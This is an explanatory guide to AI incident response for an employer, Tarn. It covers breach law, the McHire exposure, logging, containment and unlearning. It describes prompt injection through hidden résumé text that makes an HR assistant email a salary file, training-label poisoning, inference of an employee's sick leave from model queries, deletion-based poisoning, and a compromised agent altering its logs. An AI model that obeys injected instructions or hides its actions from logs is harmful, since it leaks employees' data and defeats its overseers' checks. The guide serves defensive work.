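Salaries are not on the California statute's list. If six of the 60 planners in the emailed file live in California, and the file includes a medical note for one of them, the statute requires Tarn to notify only that person. The salaries of the planners in Europe are enough to bring the file under the GDPR's rules.

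California's requirement that someone acquire the data excludes other events. The person who changed 20 recruitment decisions altered data but may not have taken any. The manager who worked out Pereira's sick leave deduced a number, and it would be hard to argue that he acquired a medical record. Thieves who copy the ranker's adapter do acquire data, but résumés rarely contain Social Security numbers or diagnoses. Some states require less. New York's law, for example, covers unauthorised access as well as acquisition, so an intruder who only viewed a listed item could trigger it.

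Since 1 January 2026, California has required companies to notify residents within 30 calendar days of discovering or learning of a breach. The statute previously set no fixed deadline. A company may take longer if the police need the delay or if it needs time to determine the scope of the breach and restore its systems. If more than 500 Californians must be notified, the company must also send a sample notice to the state's attorney general within 15 days of notifying them. A vendor that holds data for another company must tell that company about a breach immediately.

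### A timeline for the emailed salary file

One incident can start several legal deadlines at once. In *Four clocks, one incident*, Chatzitheodorou warns medical technology companies that authorities may treat the first filing as the official record and judge every later statement against it. Tarn's first notice should therefore also separate what the team has confirmed from what it suspects, and should not say that "only" 60 people are affected while the search continues. Tarn sends the notice to its lead regulator for operations across the EU, which is the regulator in the country of its main establishment.

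The hours in the table count from the moment of awareness. A regulator might argue that Tarn was already aware at 13:10, when the recruiter reported the email, so planning to report in the last hour would be unwise.

| Time | Hour | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 09:20 | – | The assistant emails the salary file to the attacker. Nobody notices. |
| Tuesday 13:10 | – | A recruiter finds an email in the sent folder that she did not write, and reports it. |
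| Tuesday 14:00 | 0 | An analyst opens the attachment, finds 60 names and confirms that the address is outside Tarn. The team records this as the moment of awareness. |
| Tuesday 14:30 | 0.5 | The team stops the assistant from sending email and secures its logs. |
| Tuesday 16:00 | 2 | The data protection officer and a lawyer classify the event as a breach with a high risk, mainly because of the medical notes. |
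| Tuesday 17:00 | 3 | Tarn asks the vendor for its records of everything the assistant read and sent since the résumé arrived. |
| Wednesday 10:00 | 20 | Tarn phones the seven planners whose medical details leaked, then emails all 60. It explains what leaked, the likely consequences, what it has done and whom they can contact. |
| Wednesday 15:00 | 25 | Tarn sends the regulator its first notice, which gives 60 people as the number confirmed so far. |
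| Thursday 12:00 | 46 | The vendor's records reveal that the same résumé triggered another email the previous Friday, with summaries of nine other employees' grievances. |
| Thursday 16:00 | 50 | Tarn tells those nine employees and raises the number in its notice to 69. |
| Friday 14:00 | 72 | The deadline for the first notice passes. |
| Thursday, four weeks later | Day 30 | California's deadline for a formal notice to the planner there whose medical details leaked. |

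## Preparing the plan: definitions, inventory, roles, vendors and logs

After the theft of the salary file, Tarn's team could shut off the assistant's email within half an hour because people had already decided who could do that, which records to keep and whom to call at the vendor. An incident response plan records these decisions. It must also define the events it covers, which is harder for AI systems than for databases.

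### McHire as a test case

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees use the recruitment platform McHire, where applicants chat with Olivia, a bot made by the vendor Paradox.ai. In June 2025, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry found they could read applicants' records. *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, their account on ian.sh, describes how they first tried prompt injection on Olivia, which failed because the bot seemed limited to preset replies. They then found a login page for Paradox staff and got in with "123456" as both username and password.

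The account belonged to a test restaurant. When they opened their own test application, the software requested it by a number close to 64,185,742. They lowered the number and received a stranger's name and contact details, along with a token for logging in as that person. The software checked that they had logged in, but not whether they were allowed to see that record.

Paradox described a smaller incident in *Responsible Security Update* (2025). The researchers downloaded seven chat records, five of which contained personal details. According to Paradox, most records in the system contained none. Seven records are too few to show how many people were exposed. If half of all records contained personal details, a random sample of seven would include at least five of them about 23% of the time.

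Paradox was also confident that nobody else had used the test account, idle since 2019. But Carroll and Curry write that anyone with a McHire account could have exploited the numbering flaw, so login records for one account can't rule out earlier misuse. An investigator would also need to know which application numbers each account had requested.

### What counts as an AI security incident

The AI Incident Database's *McDonald’s AI hiring tool’s password ‘123456’ exposed data of 64M applicants* (2025) lists the McHire exposure as incident 1179. The exposure would also qualify under a working definition that NIST takes from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a US partnership of government and industry. That definition applies the usual criteria of confidentiality, integrity and availability to AI systems and the information stored on them.

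*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, under which the attack must use an AI-specific method that traditional security systems can't identify. This definition excludes McHire, which is consistent with the view of Kobi Nissan, a software executive who told SC Media that the problem was poor security hygiene and not the AI. But it would also exclude a prompt injection that an ordinary email filter caught.

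OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) has the broadest definition, which includes any harmful or risky outcome of an AI system's behaviour, with or without an attacker. One of its examples is Air Canada's chatbot, which gave a customer a made-up refund policy. A tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

The label has practical consequences. Bruder, Lilley and Driscoll (2026), in *Responding to AI Incidents*, point out that it determines who responds, which procedure they follow and which legal duties they check. Tarn could class an event as an AI security incident if it compromises, or is about to compromise, an AI system or the data within its reach, and if the answer to either of these questions is yes:

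- Did the attack work through the way a model learns, retrieves information or responds to input?
- Does anyone have to test or rebuild a model to find or repair the damage?

| Event | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A default password exposes applicants' chats, as at McHire | Ordinary breach of an HR platform | The attack would work on any database, and people can read the exposed records directly |
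| Hidden text in a résumé makes the assistant email a salary file | AI security incident | The model followed the text |
| An intruder with a stolen password copies the ranker's adapter | AI security incident | The method is ordinary, but only tests on the adapter can show whose details a thief could extract |
| The assistant invents a sick-pay rule that is in no document | Malfunction | Nobody attacked it |
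| A Tarn tester gets the assistant to email a dummy file | Unexploited flaw | Nobody's data left, though the team must search the logs for earlier use |

The McHire flaw was exploited, because the researchers viewed five people's details. An incident's class does not affect the duty to report it, since a malfunction can also be a personal data breach.

### Whether AI attacks need their own plan

The McHire incident supports the case against a separate plan. The researchers' AI attack failed, but they then got in with a weak password. Krebs on Security (2025) later reported separate breaches involving Paradox employees in Vietnam. Attackers still rely mostly on phishing and stolen passwords, and according to Pustozerova and colleagues, they have not yet used sophisticated attacks against models on a large scale. A company that spent its whole security budget on prompt injection would be preparing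 for the less likely event.

Nobody has a good count of these incidents. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) draws 9,705 entries from three public collections of AI incidents and represents each by one media article, so such collections mainly measure what journalists notice. In a post on detecting prompt abuse, Microsoft (2026) calls prompt abuse one of the most common failures in practice, but the company sells security tools. TechInformed reports that security teams are already investigating injection attempts in Microsoft's Copilot, though this doesn't show that any attack succeeded.

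The better argument for preparing is that existing playbooks would fail at particular points. Meghnagi and colleagues note that when someone manipulates a chatbot into revealing another user's data, the network records only a normal request and reply. Bruder and colleagues warn that fixing the cause of one prompt injection does not necessarily prevent the next, whereas correcting a permission check closes a flaw like McHire's.

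Neither point requires a second plan. Most of the payroll response, from declaring an incident to notifying employees, works unchanged for an AI attack. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend extending the existing programme over about 90 days, and OWASP offers its guide as a complement to existing processes. A separate plan could delay the response, because responders often can't tell from the first alert whether an attacker used a stolen password or an injected instruction. Tarn should keep one plan and one incident lead, and add playbooks for inversion, poisoning and injection.

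### The CoSAI framework and OWASP's guide

The framework from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is dated 27 October 2025 on its cover, though the approval line inside misprints the year as 2026. Its summary sorts incidents into four groups, based mostly on the kind of failure, while the main text sorts them into five, based on the part of the system that the attacker targets or misuses.

| Event at Tarn | Group in the summary | Group in the main text |
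|---|---|---|
| A manager infers Pereira's sick leave from her score | Security vulnerabilities | Model |
| Someone changes recruiters' decisions in the training data | Security vulnerabilities | Data |
| Hidden text in a résumé instructs the assistant | Not named; closest to "adversarial evasion", under performance failures | Deployment |
| An intruder gains administrator access to the ranker's server | Not named | Infrastructure |
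| The resignation model drifts after night shifts end | Performance and robustness failures | Not named |

The grouping in the main text is more useful for attacks because it shows responders which part to isolate. Tarn should use one grouping in every report. Otherwise, the same kind of event will appear under two names in its yearly figures.

CoSAI also divides work between providers and customers. Providers, such as the company that hosts the assistant's language model, make the model robust, secure the servers and supply standard safeguards. Customers control the prompts and the data they feed in, filter what their applications do, monitor compliance and detect incidents. Tarn is therefore responsible for detecting attacks on a model it can't inspect, and it can do this only if the vendor shares its records.

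OWASP sorts signs of trouble by layer, from the model to the servers it runs on, and lists signs of an AI attack separately from signs of an ordinary intrusion. One sign of an AI attack is a series of queries with small variations, which would match the manager's forty versions of Pereira's record. For a critical incident, OWASP suggests that the team contain the damage within 15 minutes, remove the cause within four hours and restore service within eight. Those limits are realistic for an assistant that sends unwanted emails but make little sense for a poisoned ranker, because finding 20 false decisions among 40,000 applications and retraining could take weeks.

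The two guides also differ on who may switch off a model. In CoSAI's example, the incident commander is accountable for the decision, an AI engineer carries it out, and the legal team advises. OWASP gives the decision to a "model governance lead", who also checks documentation and compliance. CoSAI's choice is better for emergencies, since an incident commander is on call at night.

Both guides leave gaps for an employer. They concentrate on language models and weren't written for a scoring model like Tarn's resignation formula. CoSAI supplies six sample playbooks in a format that software can run, covering poisoning, injection and one cloud attack, but not model inversion. Its injection playbook ends by alerting the security team and logging the event, without checking whether personal data left the company. CoSAI's table of roles omits HR, and when someone declares an incident, the legal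 team is only informed. Under a 72-hour deadline, Tarn's data protection officer should be involved from that moment.

### An inventory with a legal status for each item

During an incident, responders need to know which artifacts each AI product has left behind, who owns them and whose data they may contain, so a list of products is not enough. Tarn's inventory could include these entries.

| Artifact | Owner | Legal status | What responders will need |
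|---|---|---|---|
| Resignation formula | Workforce analytics | Probably anonymous; its scores and explanation reports are personal data | The training settings and the version of the training set |
| Ranker's adapter, one per quarter | Recruitment systems | Personal data unless strong tests show otherwise | A list of applicants for every training round |
| Embedding index | HR services | Personal data, some of it about health | A table linking each embedding to its passage and the people named there |
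| Prompt logs | Security | Personal data | Access rules and deletion dates |
| Agent memory | HR services | Personal data | The source of every note |
| Copies at the vendor | Contract manager | Personal data that the vendor holds as processor | An emergency contact and the vendor's retention period |

Each legal status needs a date and a reason, because the status can change. A responder who reads "Anonymous, tested March 2026 against queries only" would know that the assessment doesn't cover stolen weights.

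OWASP recommends recording a checksum for each model file. A checksum is a short code that software calculates from the file, and it changes if anyone alters even one weight. It can reveal that an intruder replaced the ranker, but a ranker that Tarn itself trained on false labels will have the expected checksum.

The inventory can also prevent an adapter from outlasting the list of people in its training data. Tarn could set a rule that whoever deletes the last copy of a list must delete the adapter too.

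### Severity levels that include the employee

Under OWASP's scheme, the team scores an incident from 1 (low) to 4 (critical) in five areas: the AI's performance, data and intellectual property, availability, reputation and finances, and repair effort. The highest score sets the overall level, so low scores in other areas can't offset one serious effect.

All five areas describe damage to the organisation or its systems. The manager who worked out Pereira's sick leave disrupted nothing, cost Tarn nothing and left nothing to repair, so the team might score the incident 2 for data and 1 for everything else. For Pereira, the incident is serious because her manager can now hold her injury against her. The Velm poisoning barely changed overall accuracy, so it would score 1 for performance even though qualified applicants were losing interviews.

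Tarn should therefore add a sixth area for harm to individuals. It could give at least a 3 to any event that reveals health or grievance data about one identifiable person, or that may have led to someone losing a job, pay or leave. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests also asking whether the incident is ongoing and whether the agent has broad permissions. Both questions help early, before anyone knows what the attacker took.

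### Who may switch a system off

The responder on duty has to act before the facts are clear. Suppose switching the assistant off for an afternoon costs Tarn €3,000 in extra HR work, and letting a real attack continue would cause €100,000 of harm. Switching it off is then worthwhile if the probability of a real attack is above 3%. A responder who has to wake a director first, or fears blame for a false alarm, will probably wait for much stronger evidence. The plan should therefore give the responder on duty written authority to switch the assistant off.

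| Decision | Who makes it | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the assistant or one of its tools | Incident lead on duty, alone | Head of HR services, told within an hour |
| Pause the résumé ranker | Incident lead on duty | Head of recruitment, whose staff read applications themselves in the meantime |
| Open the stored conversations of a named employee | Incident lead and a company lawyer together | Data protection officer advises; works council hears of it |
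| Notify the regulator | Head of legal | Data protection officer advises |
| Switch a system back on | Head of HR services | Incident lead must agree first |

Bruder and colleagues say a company should assign roles in advance to several groups, including HR, which is likely to own the data. HR knows which interviews took place, who relied on a wrong answer about leave, and how to tell an employee that her medical details have leaked. But HR staff may also be suspects, because they can edit the wiki and the recruitment database. The plan therefore needs a substitute for every HR role, and the substitute should not report to the person under investigation.

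In many EU countries, employees elect a works council to represent them in dealings with the employer. Germany's Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A log of every question that staff ask the HR assistant very probably falls under this rule. Before an incident, Tarn should agree with the council on what it logs, who may read the logs and whether it may use them in disciplinary cases. Negotiating this during an attack would take days, and evidence Tarn collected without an agreement may start a second dispute.

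### What to require from vendors

After the McHire incident, McDonald's said it had ordered Paradox to fix the problem immediately, according to Communications of the ACM. A customer can do little more at that stage, so the useful terms have to be in the contract already.

The first group of terms concerns notice. The GDPR sets no deadline in hours for processors to give notice, so Tarn could specify 24 hours. It should also ask vendors to report serious flaws that nobody has yet exploited, because it may want to disconnect a tool while the vendor works on a fix. Outsiders need a way to report problems too. Carroll and Curry found no security contact for Paradox and had to email people at random. Paradox has since published an address and announced a programme that rewards people for reporting flaws.

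Terms on logs should state what the vendor records, how long it keeps the records and how quickly it will hand them over. Tarn also needs the right to have the vendor suspend deletion as soon as Tarn suspects an incident. If the vendor deletes logs after 30 days and takes 20 days to answer a request, it may have only 10 days of records left from before the request.

The contract should include separate terms for retraining. It should say whether the vendor may train on Tarn's prompts, since that would put employee data into a model that Tarn can't delete. Bruder and colleagues describe a payroll vendor that uses a client's data without permission to demonstrate a new fraud-detection tool. The vendor should announce model changes in advance and keep the previous version available for a few months, so that investigators can test the model that was running. For a ranker that Tarn buys, the contract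 should also say who pays for retraining if someone poisons the data.

Security tests are worth requiring, but they can miss flaws. Paradox had commissioned penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system, and none had found the numbering flaw.

### Logs that let an investigator replay an event

Investigators can't reliably reproduce what a language model did, so they must reconstruct it from records. The table combines fields that CoSAI, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, and Pustozerova and colleagues recommend.

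| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Time, and one ID for all the steps of a conversation | The order of events across the assistant, the index and the email system |
| The user, the agent's own account, and for whom it was acting | Whose permissions opened a file |
| Model version and settings | Which model produced the answer |
| System prompt (the standing instructions that Tarn's software adds to every question) | Which rules applied that day |
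| The user's question and the exact answer | What the person asked and saw |
| ID and version of every retrieved document | Whether planted text reached the model |
| Each tool call, with its inputs, its result and any human approval | What the agent sent, and to whom |
| Each memory read and write, with the source of the note | Where a false note came from and which later conversations used it |
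| Changes to permissions and connected systems | What the agent could reach at the time |

The last row matters because people often reduce an agent's permissions during an incident. Microsoft (2026), introducing a playbook for investigating AI activity, says investigators should establish what data an agent was authorised to access and whether it used that access as expected.

Tarn's other two systems need different records. For the resignation model, the log should include the values each user entered. Without them, the manager's forty versions of Pereira's record look like forty routine checks. For the ranker, Tarn needs the old and new values of every changed recruiter decision, the account that made the change, and the time.

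Pustozerova and colleagues also list authentication tokens, the codes that let an agent into other systems. Recording which token the agent used is sensible, but the log shouldn't contain a working copy, because anyone who stole the log could use the token to get into those systems. They also warn that a compromised agent may alter logs to hide what it did. Tarn should send the records to a separate system where the agent can add entries but can't change or delete them.

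If investigators use an AI tool to search the logs, it could follow instructions that the attacker left in them, so CoSAI suggests running such tools in isolation. Meghnagi and colleagues note that a commercial model's safety rules may also make it refuse to analyse hostile text. They advise arranging access to another model beforehand, such as an open-weight one.

### Full records and staff privacy

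Employees ask an HR assistant about illness, debts and conflicts with their managers, and a complete log keeps all of this in one place for years. Employees who know that may stop asking. Storage is rarely an obstacle. If Tarn's assistant handles 2,000 conversations a day and each takes up 50 kilobytes with its retrieved passages, a year of logs comes to about 37 gigabytes.

As a compromise, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests storing prompts with personal details masked, or storing only a hash, which is a code calculated from the text. If Tarn masks the names, it may be unable to tell whose data leaked. With hashes, the team can confirm that a prompt matches a text it already has, but only if every letter is the same, and it can't recover an unknown prompt from its hash. Hashes also don't fully protect privacy, because someone can guess a short question and check whether its hash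 matches.

Meghnagi and colleagues would keep the content but treat the logs as an archive of sensitive data, with strict access, fixed deletion dates and masking where feasible. Tarn could go further and store the text separately from the record of events. Document IDs, tool calls, recipients and version numbers show what happened without repeating what an employee wrote about her health. They are still personal data, but they are much less revealing, so Tarn has a stronger reason to keep them longer.

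According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the AI Act requires logging throughout a high-risk system's lifetime and at least six months' retention, but doesn't prescribe fields for tool calls or memory writes. For employment systems, these duties have been postponed to December 2027. Pustozerova and colleagues also point out that six months may be too short to catch an attacker who works gradually. If someone changes recruiters' decisions in January and Tarn notices in mid-November, a six-month log goes back only to mid-May and no longer contains the evidence.

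Keeping everything for longer would be hard to reconcile with the GDPR, which requires companies to limit how much data they hold and how long they keep it. Setting different retention periods for different records would meet most of the need.

| Record | Possible retention at Tarn | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full text of conversations | Six months, encrypted; two people must agree to open it | Most sensitive, and most useful soon after an event |
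| IDs, tool calls, recipients and versions | 18 months | Covers a slow attack and the time to investigate it |
| Changes to recruiters' decisions | As long as Tarn uses any model that learned from them, plus a year | False labels keep their effect through every retraining |
| Source of each memory note | As long as the note exists | A false note can outlive the log of the email that planted it |

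No regulator has approved these periods, and Pustozerova and colleagues consider the trade-off between keeping evidence and data minimisation largely unstudied. Tarn would have to justify each period in writing and discuss it with the works council, particularly the period for recruiters' decisions, because those records also show how individual recruiters work.

### A tabletop exercise for Tarn

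In a tabletop exercise, the people named in the plan talk through an invented incident while a facilitator reveals new facts. CoSAI recommends one every quarter, with changing scenarios. Bruder and colleagues suggest several small-group sessions as well as a large one, and see them partly as a chance to decide questions the plan leaves open.

Tarn's exercise uses a planted wiki page and takes two hours. The participants are the incident lead, a machine-learning engineer, the head of HR services, a lawyer, the data protection officer, a works council member and someone from the vendor.

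| Minute | What the facilitator reveals | What the group must decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An employee tells the works council that the assistant said sick pay ends after ten days. The real policy has no such limit. | Is this a malfunction or a possible attack, and who opens the case? |
| 15 | The answer came from a wiki page that someone edited seven months ago. | How can Tarn find everyone who received it? |
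| 35 | The page also has hidden text that tells the assistant to email sick-leave records to an outside address. | Who disables email, and does the 72-hour period start now? |
| 50 | The assistant sent three such emails this month, one with Joan Pereira's record. The vendor's logs go back only 30 days. | What can Tarn say about the six months before that? |
| 70 | The edit came from the account of the HR officer who was about to phone the affected employees. | Who takes over, and who may open the officer's conversations? |
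| 95 | The vendor offers to install a newer model tonight. | What must Tarn save first? |

The group should open the case as a suspected loss of integrity at minute 0. At minute 15, the full text of the oldest conversations is gone, but the document IDs still show which employees' questions retrieved the page. The hidden text at minute 35 is reason to disable email immediately, but it is only grounds for suspecting a breach. The 72 hours start at minute 50, when the group learns that personal data has left.

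Tarn's own record of recipients covers the months that the vendor's logs miss. If the group can't say where that record is, that gap matters more than any wrong answer in the discussion. At minute 70, the use of the officer's account doesn't prove that the officer was responsible, since an attacker may have stolen the password. The officer should still step aside while the substitute makes the calls.

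Tarn should follow the discussion with a practical test on dummy records, because a discussion can't show whether the logs work. An engineer plants a harmless instruction in a test document, and a colleague who doesn't know which document it is has an hour to reconstruct the conversation from the logs alone. Someone also calls the vendor's emergency number on a Saturday night. Tarn assigns each failure an owner and a deadline, and repeats the failed step in the next quarter's exercise.

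## Containing an attack and restoring the system

Responders have to stop the harm without destroying the evidence of its cause, and published advice differs on whether to contain the attack or preserve the evidence first. CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment, including copies of the model's weights and the index. Microsoft recommends containing first and investigating in parallel. A team can mostly resolve this conflict by asking which steps erase evidence. Tarn switches off the HR assistant's email tool at once, because that takes seconds and erases nothing. It makes copies before clearing the assistant's memory, deleting a document from the index or installing a new model version, because those steps erase evidence.

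### Forty queries about one employee

A monitoring rule alerts the security team to forty queries in twelve minutes from one manager's account. Every query describes an employee with six years of service and a grievance, and only the number of sick days changes. To triage the alert, the team checks whether the fixed values identify a real person. Of the 30 people the manager supervises, only Joan Pereira matches them. If 200 employees had matched, the manager might just have been exploring how the model works.

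The analyst saves the values the manager entered, the scores he received, the model version and the dashboard's rounding settings. The incident lead then stops all managers from entering hypothetical records, because suspending one account would leave the others able to use the same method. Ordinary scores stay available. The lead also ends this manager's sessions and makes him log in again, in case someone has stolen his password.

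Tarn replays the queries on the saved version and finds that only 19 sick days would produce Pereira's score. A search of older logs turns up a similar series of queries about a colleague with five years of service and no grievance. Her score of 10% fits five, six or seven sick days, so he could only narrow her total to that range.

To remove the cause, Tarn permanently blocks hypothetical records and replaces exact scores with a flag. The flag still reveals some information, as the earlier calculation showed, so an engineer tests the new dashboard before it returns to full use. The engineer guesses which of 200 employees had long sick leave, once using the dashboard and once using general staff statistics. If the guesses are clearly more accurate with the dashboard, Tarn has to show managers less or remove sick leave from the model.

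### Twenty false decisions in the ranker's training data

In mid-November, a recruiter remarks that no Velm College graduate has reached a shortlist since spring. Model drift, bias or a few weak applicants could all explain that. To triage the report, responders compare the stored decisions with records that the ranker doesn't learn from. They find that interview calendars list 20 people whom the database shows as rejected.

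Before anyone corrects the database, the team copies it and its change log. The team also copies every adapter since last winter, each adapter's training set and settings, and all scores since April, when the first poisoned version came into use. The incident lead pauses the ranker, cancels the next training run and suspends the account that made the changes. Recruiters read applications themselves in the meantime.

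CoSAI's playbook for poisoned training data would give Tarn only two working steps, a script that scans for unusual data or labels and a manual review of the results. It doesn't cover pausing the model, retraining it or finding the people it rejected. The scan might also miss this attack, since each of the 20 false rejections looks plausible by itself.

The team has to find nearly all of the poisoned records. If it corrects only ten, 20 of the 50 Velm records show an interview and the ranker's average prediction for Velm graduates is 40%. Correcting 16 raises it to 52%, still short of the original 60%. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem in image classifiers. When an attacker manipulated 1% of the training data, identifying 80% of the manipulated images and retraining without them was not enough to remove the effect.

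The poisoned ranker also added false labels to the training data. It turned down six Velm graduates between April and September, and they entered the October training set as rejections. If Tarn corrected the original 20 decisions but kept those six, the average would be 30 in 56, or 54%. The team leaves the six out until a recruiter has read their applications.

After retraining, the team tests the ranker on 200 pairs of résumés that differ only in the college, and compares the scores with the winter version's. The team also tests accuracy, using the calendars to establish the correct decisions. It puts the ranker back into use if Velm graduates score about as they did in winter and no other group's scores have shifted without a reason. For the first month, recruiters also read a random 5% of the applications the ranker rejects.

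### Hidden text that made the assistant send an email

The emailed salary file needed a faster response. Triage in this case depends on whether the assistant took an action that no user requested and could take it again. Both were true, so the team disabled email first. The team then saved the original résumé file, the full prompts and raw outputs, the tool call records, the index and an export of the assistant's memory.

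CoSAI's injection playbook bases the next step on where the injected text came from. If a user typed it, the playbook calls for quarantining the session. If it was in the agent's configuration, the agent is taken offline. But if it was in a retrieved document, as at Tarn, the playbook calls only for filtering or re-ranking that document. The email tool would keep working, and a second résumé with the same paragraph could cause another theft. The playbook also relies on known templates to detect injections, which an attacker can avoid by rewording the text. CoSAI's general advice for agents, to disable their tools and check their permissions, suits this case better.

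Its playbooks for retrieval and memory attacks are more complete. For a poisoned index, responders remove and review the suspicious item, then regenerate the embeddings. For a poisoned memory, they suspend the affected part, save a snapshot, compare the entries with earlier harmless ones, and delete or relabel the false ones. However, neither playbook includes a search for people who acted on a wrong answer or for new notes the agent wrote after reading a false entry.

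Tarn can find those notes by following the IDs in its logs. Suppose the assistant fetched the résumé in 14 conversations and saved three notes during them. It used those notes in nine later conversations and saved a fourth, which it has not used yet. The team reviews all 23 conversations and four notes, and stops when a round of searching finds nothing new. It also replaces any password or access token that appeared in an answer. TechInformed reports that Microsoft's investigation playbook calls for this even if there is no sign that anyone used the credential.

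Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* divides the work into three stages. In the first hour, the team limits the harm, which at Tarn means disabling email. Over the next 24 hours, it looks for variants of the attack, such as other résumés with hidden text or the same address. The team then makes a lasting fix, which can take days or weeks. At Tarn, this means reducing the assistant's privileges while it reads a résumé.

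### How many clean tests are enough

Before changing the assistant, an engineer replays the attack on a copy with dummy personnel files and a mail server that delivers nothing. One failed attempt would prove little. If an attack succeeds with probability p each time, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, the engineer needs

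n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 5%, this gives 58.4, hence the 59 runs mentioned earlier.

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The same numbers apply after a repair. If 59 attempts all fail, the engineer can be about 95% confident that the success rate is below 5%. A rate of 1% would still produce 59 failures in a row about 55% of the time. Even at a rate of 0.1%, 500 conversations that fetch the text would give a 39% chance of at least one theft.

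Each attempt has to start from the same snapshot of the assistant's memory, or earlier attempts may influence later ones. The wording has to vary too, because 59 repetitions of one paragraph test only that paragraph. Twenty wordings with 59 attempts each come to 1,180 runs, which software can complete overnight. The rule that blocks email needs far fewer tests, because ordinary software gives the same result every time.

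Tests can't cover everything recruiters will ask, so Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage, with criteria for ending it. Suppose 30 conversations a day involve résumés and Tarn wants to detect a remaining fault that affects 0.5% of them. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault, Tarn needs to watch 598 conversations, which takes about 20 days. Tarn closes the incident if the assistant takes no unrequested action in that time. CoSAI suggests holding the review meeting within one or two weeks of resolving the incident.

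### Estimating exposure without a list of files

When Tarn attacks its own copy of a stolen adapter, some answers will be right by chance, so the test needs a control. Tarn could adapt the audit that Hu, Tian and colleagues used in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026). They gave a model the text around a private detail, hid the detail, and compared the model's answers with those of a control model that had never trained on the detail.

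1. Choose 400 applicants at random from the training set and hide one detail in each application, such as the last employer.
2. Have the stolen version complete each text 20 times and keep its most frequent answer.
3. Train a control adapter without those 400 applications and repeat the test.
4. Subtract the control's score from the stolen version's score.

Suppose that, in a test of 400 applicants, the stolen version names the right employer for 52 and the control for 32. The control gets some right because many applicants come from the same few warehouses. The difference of 20, or 5%, suggests that about 2,000 of the 40,000 applicants are exposed. If only the stolen version was right for 26 applicants and only the control was right for six, the 95% range for that estimate is roughly 900 to 3,100.

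That estimate covers only one detail, and phone numbers need a separate test. Hu, Tian and colleagues say their recovery methods are far from optimal and their results are an underestimate.

If an intruder only queried a model, Tarn can narrow the estimate by replaying the logged queries and counting the details that the answers reveal, as it did with the manager's queries.

### Rollback, retraining and shards

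A team has four main ways to remove what a model has learned. The table compares them for the ranker.

| Method | Applications to process again | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back to the winter version | None | Loses everything the ranker has learned since, and helps only if the version predates the attack |
| Retrain on corrected data | 40,000 | Keeps the effect of any false record that nobody found |
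| Retrain only the affected shards | About 2,000 for one record, or 25,600 for 20 scattered ones | Tarn must have divided the data before the attack |
| Approximate unlearning | The records to forget and a small sample of others | May hide information without removing it |

When a former applicant requests deletion, Tarn knows exactly which record to remove, unlike in a poisoning attack. Retraining without that record solves the problem but takes a lot of computation. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to reduce that computation by dividing the training data into separate parts, called shards. A separate model is trained on each shard, and the models' predictions are combined, for example by majority vote. Removing a record then means retraining only the model that learned from it.

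With N records in S shards, removing K scattered records at once requires reprocessing an average of

N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

records. For Tarn's 40,000 applications in 20 shards, one deletion costs about 2,000. Twenty scattered deletions cost about 25,600, or 64% of a full retraining, and 60 cost 95%. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that the benefit disappears at about three times as many deletions as shards. It lasts longer if the records that people are likely to delete are in the same shard.

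They also saved the weights at intervals while training on each shard, so that retraining could start just before the unwanted record. Tarn's engineers could do something similar with its quarterly versions, starting from the winter adapter and repeating the later rounds with corrected data.

In their tests, using 20 shards with 50 saved stages per shard made retraining 4.63 times faster for eight deletions from a set of purchase records, and 2.45 times faster for 18 deletions from photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, retraining was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19 points, although starting from a pretrained model reduced that drop to about two points. Tarn's ranker also starts from a pretrained model, but each of its shards would contain only two or three Velm graduates,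 so the combined ranker might learn little about small groups.

Sharding also works for decision trees, according to *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022), so Tarn could use it for a more complicated resignation model.

### Approximate unlearning and poisoned data

Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights without repeating the training. One common method trains the model to increase its error on the records to be unlearned, while using a second set of records to keep its other answers stable. Another trains the model to reply "I don't know" when asked about the records to be unlearned.

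The evidence that machine unlearning removes the effects of poisoned data is weak. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested several unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed against every type of poisoning tested, even with a fairly large computing budget, and offered limited benefit over retraining. *MUBox* (2025) found that results varied greatly with the attack, even when the defender knew every poisoned record.

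Selective synaptic dampening, which weakens the weights that matter most to the records a team wants to forget, did better against backdoors. In experiments by Goel and colleagues, it removed a backdoor when they had identified only 10% of the poisoned images, but overall accuracy dropped significantly. A modified version in *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) reduced the average drop from 5.68% to 1.41%. However, the original method failed completely when the attacker had swapped labels between two classes, which is closer to what happened at Tarn.

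Deletion can be part of an attack. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes an attacker who adds poisoned records along with others that cancel their effect, then asks for the second group to be deleted. Suppose someone with database access adds 50 invented Velm graduates, 30 marked "interview" and 20 marked "reject". The share marked "interview" stays at 60%. If Tarn later grants deletion requests in the names of the first 30, that share falls to 30 in 70, or 43%, and the ranker stops recommending typical Velm graduates. Tarn should therefore check that a person asking for deletion exists, and repeat its fairness tests after every retraining.

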